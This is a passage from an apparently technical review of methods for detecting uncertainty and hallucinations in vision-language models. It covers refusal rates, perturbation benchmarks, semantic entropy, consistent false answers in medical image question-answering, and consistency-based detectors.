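Answer length works so well because some models decline to answer. Gemma 4 refused 71% of the questions about poor pictures and 3% of those about clean ones, whereas InternVL3.5 refused 8% and 1%. After controlling for length, the best score based on repeated answers for poor pictures was 0.67 on Gemma 4 and only 0.51 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system that uses these models could check for refusals before generating ten more answers.

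The benchmark includes VL-Uncertainty but not Visual Semantic Entropy. With the same sampling settings, VL-Uncertainty did worse than semantic entropy in ten of twelve comparisons on Qwen2.5-VL and the first three models in the table, so altering the picture and the question together usually made detection worse.

Wang and colleagues also damaged clean examples on purpose, with fifteen families of perturbation:

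- Seven change the picture: blur, noise, brightness, pixelation, inverted colours, blacked-out pixels, and random black and white pixels.
- Five change the question: typing errors, dropped words, shuffled phrases, and rewrites that make it invalid or subjective.
- Three change how the two fit together: a question that could refer to several objects, a question about something not visible, and a picture with the relevant region hidden.

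Researchers measured how often a score rose after the input was damaged. Because repeated answers vary even without damage, they compared this rate with how often the score rose between two batches of answers to the same undamaged input. For three scores based on repeated answers, the rate exceeded this baseline in 117 of 168 settings with damaged pictures, 61 of 120 with damaged questions, and 16 of 40 with a damaged fit.

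The benchmark may partly explain the low figure for the last group, because a language model wrote some of the ambiguous questions and nobody checked that they were ambiguous. In a control with computer-generated scenes, the researchers edited questions so that several objects fitted the description exactly. On two models, this raised the rate by 0.28 more than a harmless edit did.

A rise in the score was still a weak sign that damage to the input had turned a right answer into a wrong one. It identified these cases with a median AUROC of 0.60, while the score on the damaged input alone reached 0.69. Similarly, in CoVer, the average confidence over copies was more useful than the drop in confidence.

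### Ambiguity or missing knowledge

As with image B in the first section, the same instability can have different causes. Ten answers to "What animal is this?" could split 7, 2 and 1 because the picture is blurred, because it shows two animals and the question could refer to either, or because the model never learned to name the animal.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark shows that scores rise when the picture is poor or the question is unclear, but not that the scores can distinguish the two problems. It compares each problem only with clean examples, with an AUROC of 0.77 for poor pictures and 0.84 for unclear questions, so a high score could come from either. Wang and colleagues say that attributing uncertainty to its source remains to be tested, and that their benchmark doesn't cover uncertainty from gaps in a model's knowledge.

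The noise experiments by Huy and colleagues come a little closer to testing whether the model fails to recognise the picture. They looked at wrong answers for which the model's internal representation of the picture seemed confident. Repeated sampling gave low entropy, and adding noise to the picture raised it, which suggests that sampling had missed an ambiguity in the picture. But they tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise would raise entropy less for right ones. Their main results separate right answers from wrong ones regardless of what caused the error, and some errors on general-knowledge questions surely come from not knowing the fact.

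None of these studies tests novelty detection. That would require clear pictures of things known to be absent from the training data, with clear questions about them, and few people could identify such things for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

### The same false answer every time

Models that answer in words can also repeat the same mistakes, as the classifiers did on retinal scans. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors by text-only models persisted through ten repeated answers. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between repeated answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that detection methods for text models "detect consistency, not correctness".

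Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same with images in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*. They asked seven models yes/no questions from three medical datasets, and semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.555. They then removed the image, replaced it with a black one, or swapped in one from another patient.

| Picture | Accuracy | Average confidence | Same answer as with the real picture |
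|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 76% | 0.87 | |
| None | 54% | 0.79 | 60% |
| Black | 54% | 0.79 | 57% |
| Another medical image | 56% | 0.90 | 62% |

With the wrong picture, the models were barely better than guessing but more confident than with the right one. Two unrelated sets of yes/no answers with these proportions of "yes" would agree about half the time, so the figures in the last column are less striking than they look. The column also includes both right and wrong answers.

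Wu and colleagues turned the experiment into a detector. If an answer depends on the picture, the margin between "yes" and "no" should shrink when the picture is removed. Their detector measures how the margin changes when the picture is missing, black, noisy or blurred, and learns from labelled answers how to weigh these changes. It scored 0.736, against 0.586 for the best of an existing family of sampling-based methods. Checking only whether the answer changed scored 0.538, so this measure again lost most of the information. Part of the detector's advantage may come from ordinary confidence, since a wide margin can shrink more, and the main comparison includes no score based on the original margin alone.

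Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *UHP Detection*, found that some false answers stay the same when the image is altered but fail a check for logical consistency. For example, a model that wrongly detects a cat in a photograph may accept "There is a cat in the image" for every altered copy, and also accept "There is no cat in the image". The contradiction exposes the mistake, which testing on altered copies alone would miss.

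Researchers gave the model each statement and its negation, with ten altered pictures and several rewordings, and trained a small classifier on the patterns of agreement. On one benchmark, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.84 for three models, against 0.55 to 0.64 for VL-Uncertainty. Removing either the altered pictures or the rewordings made the classifier worse. On a harder benchmark, its AUROC was 0.79 and 0.72 for two models but 0.605 for the third, below the 0.632 from the average entropy of the words in a single answer.
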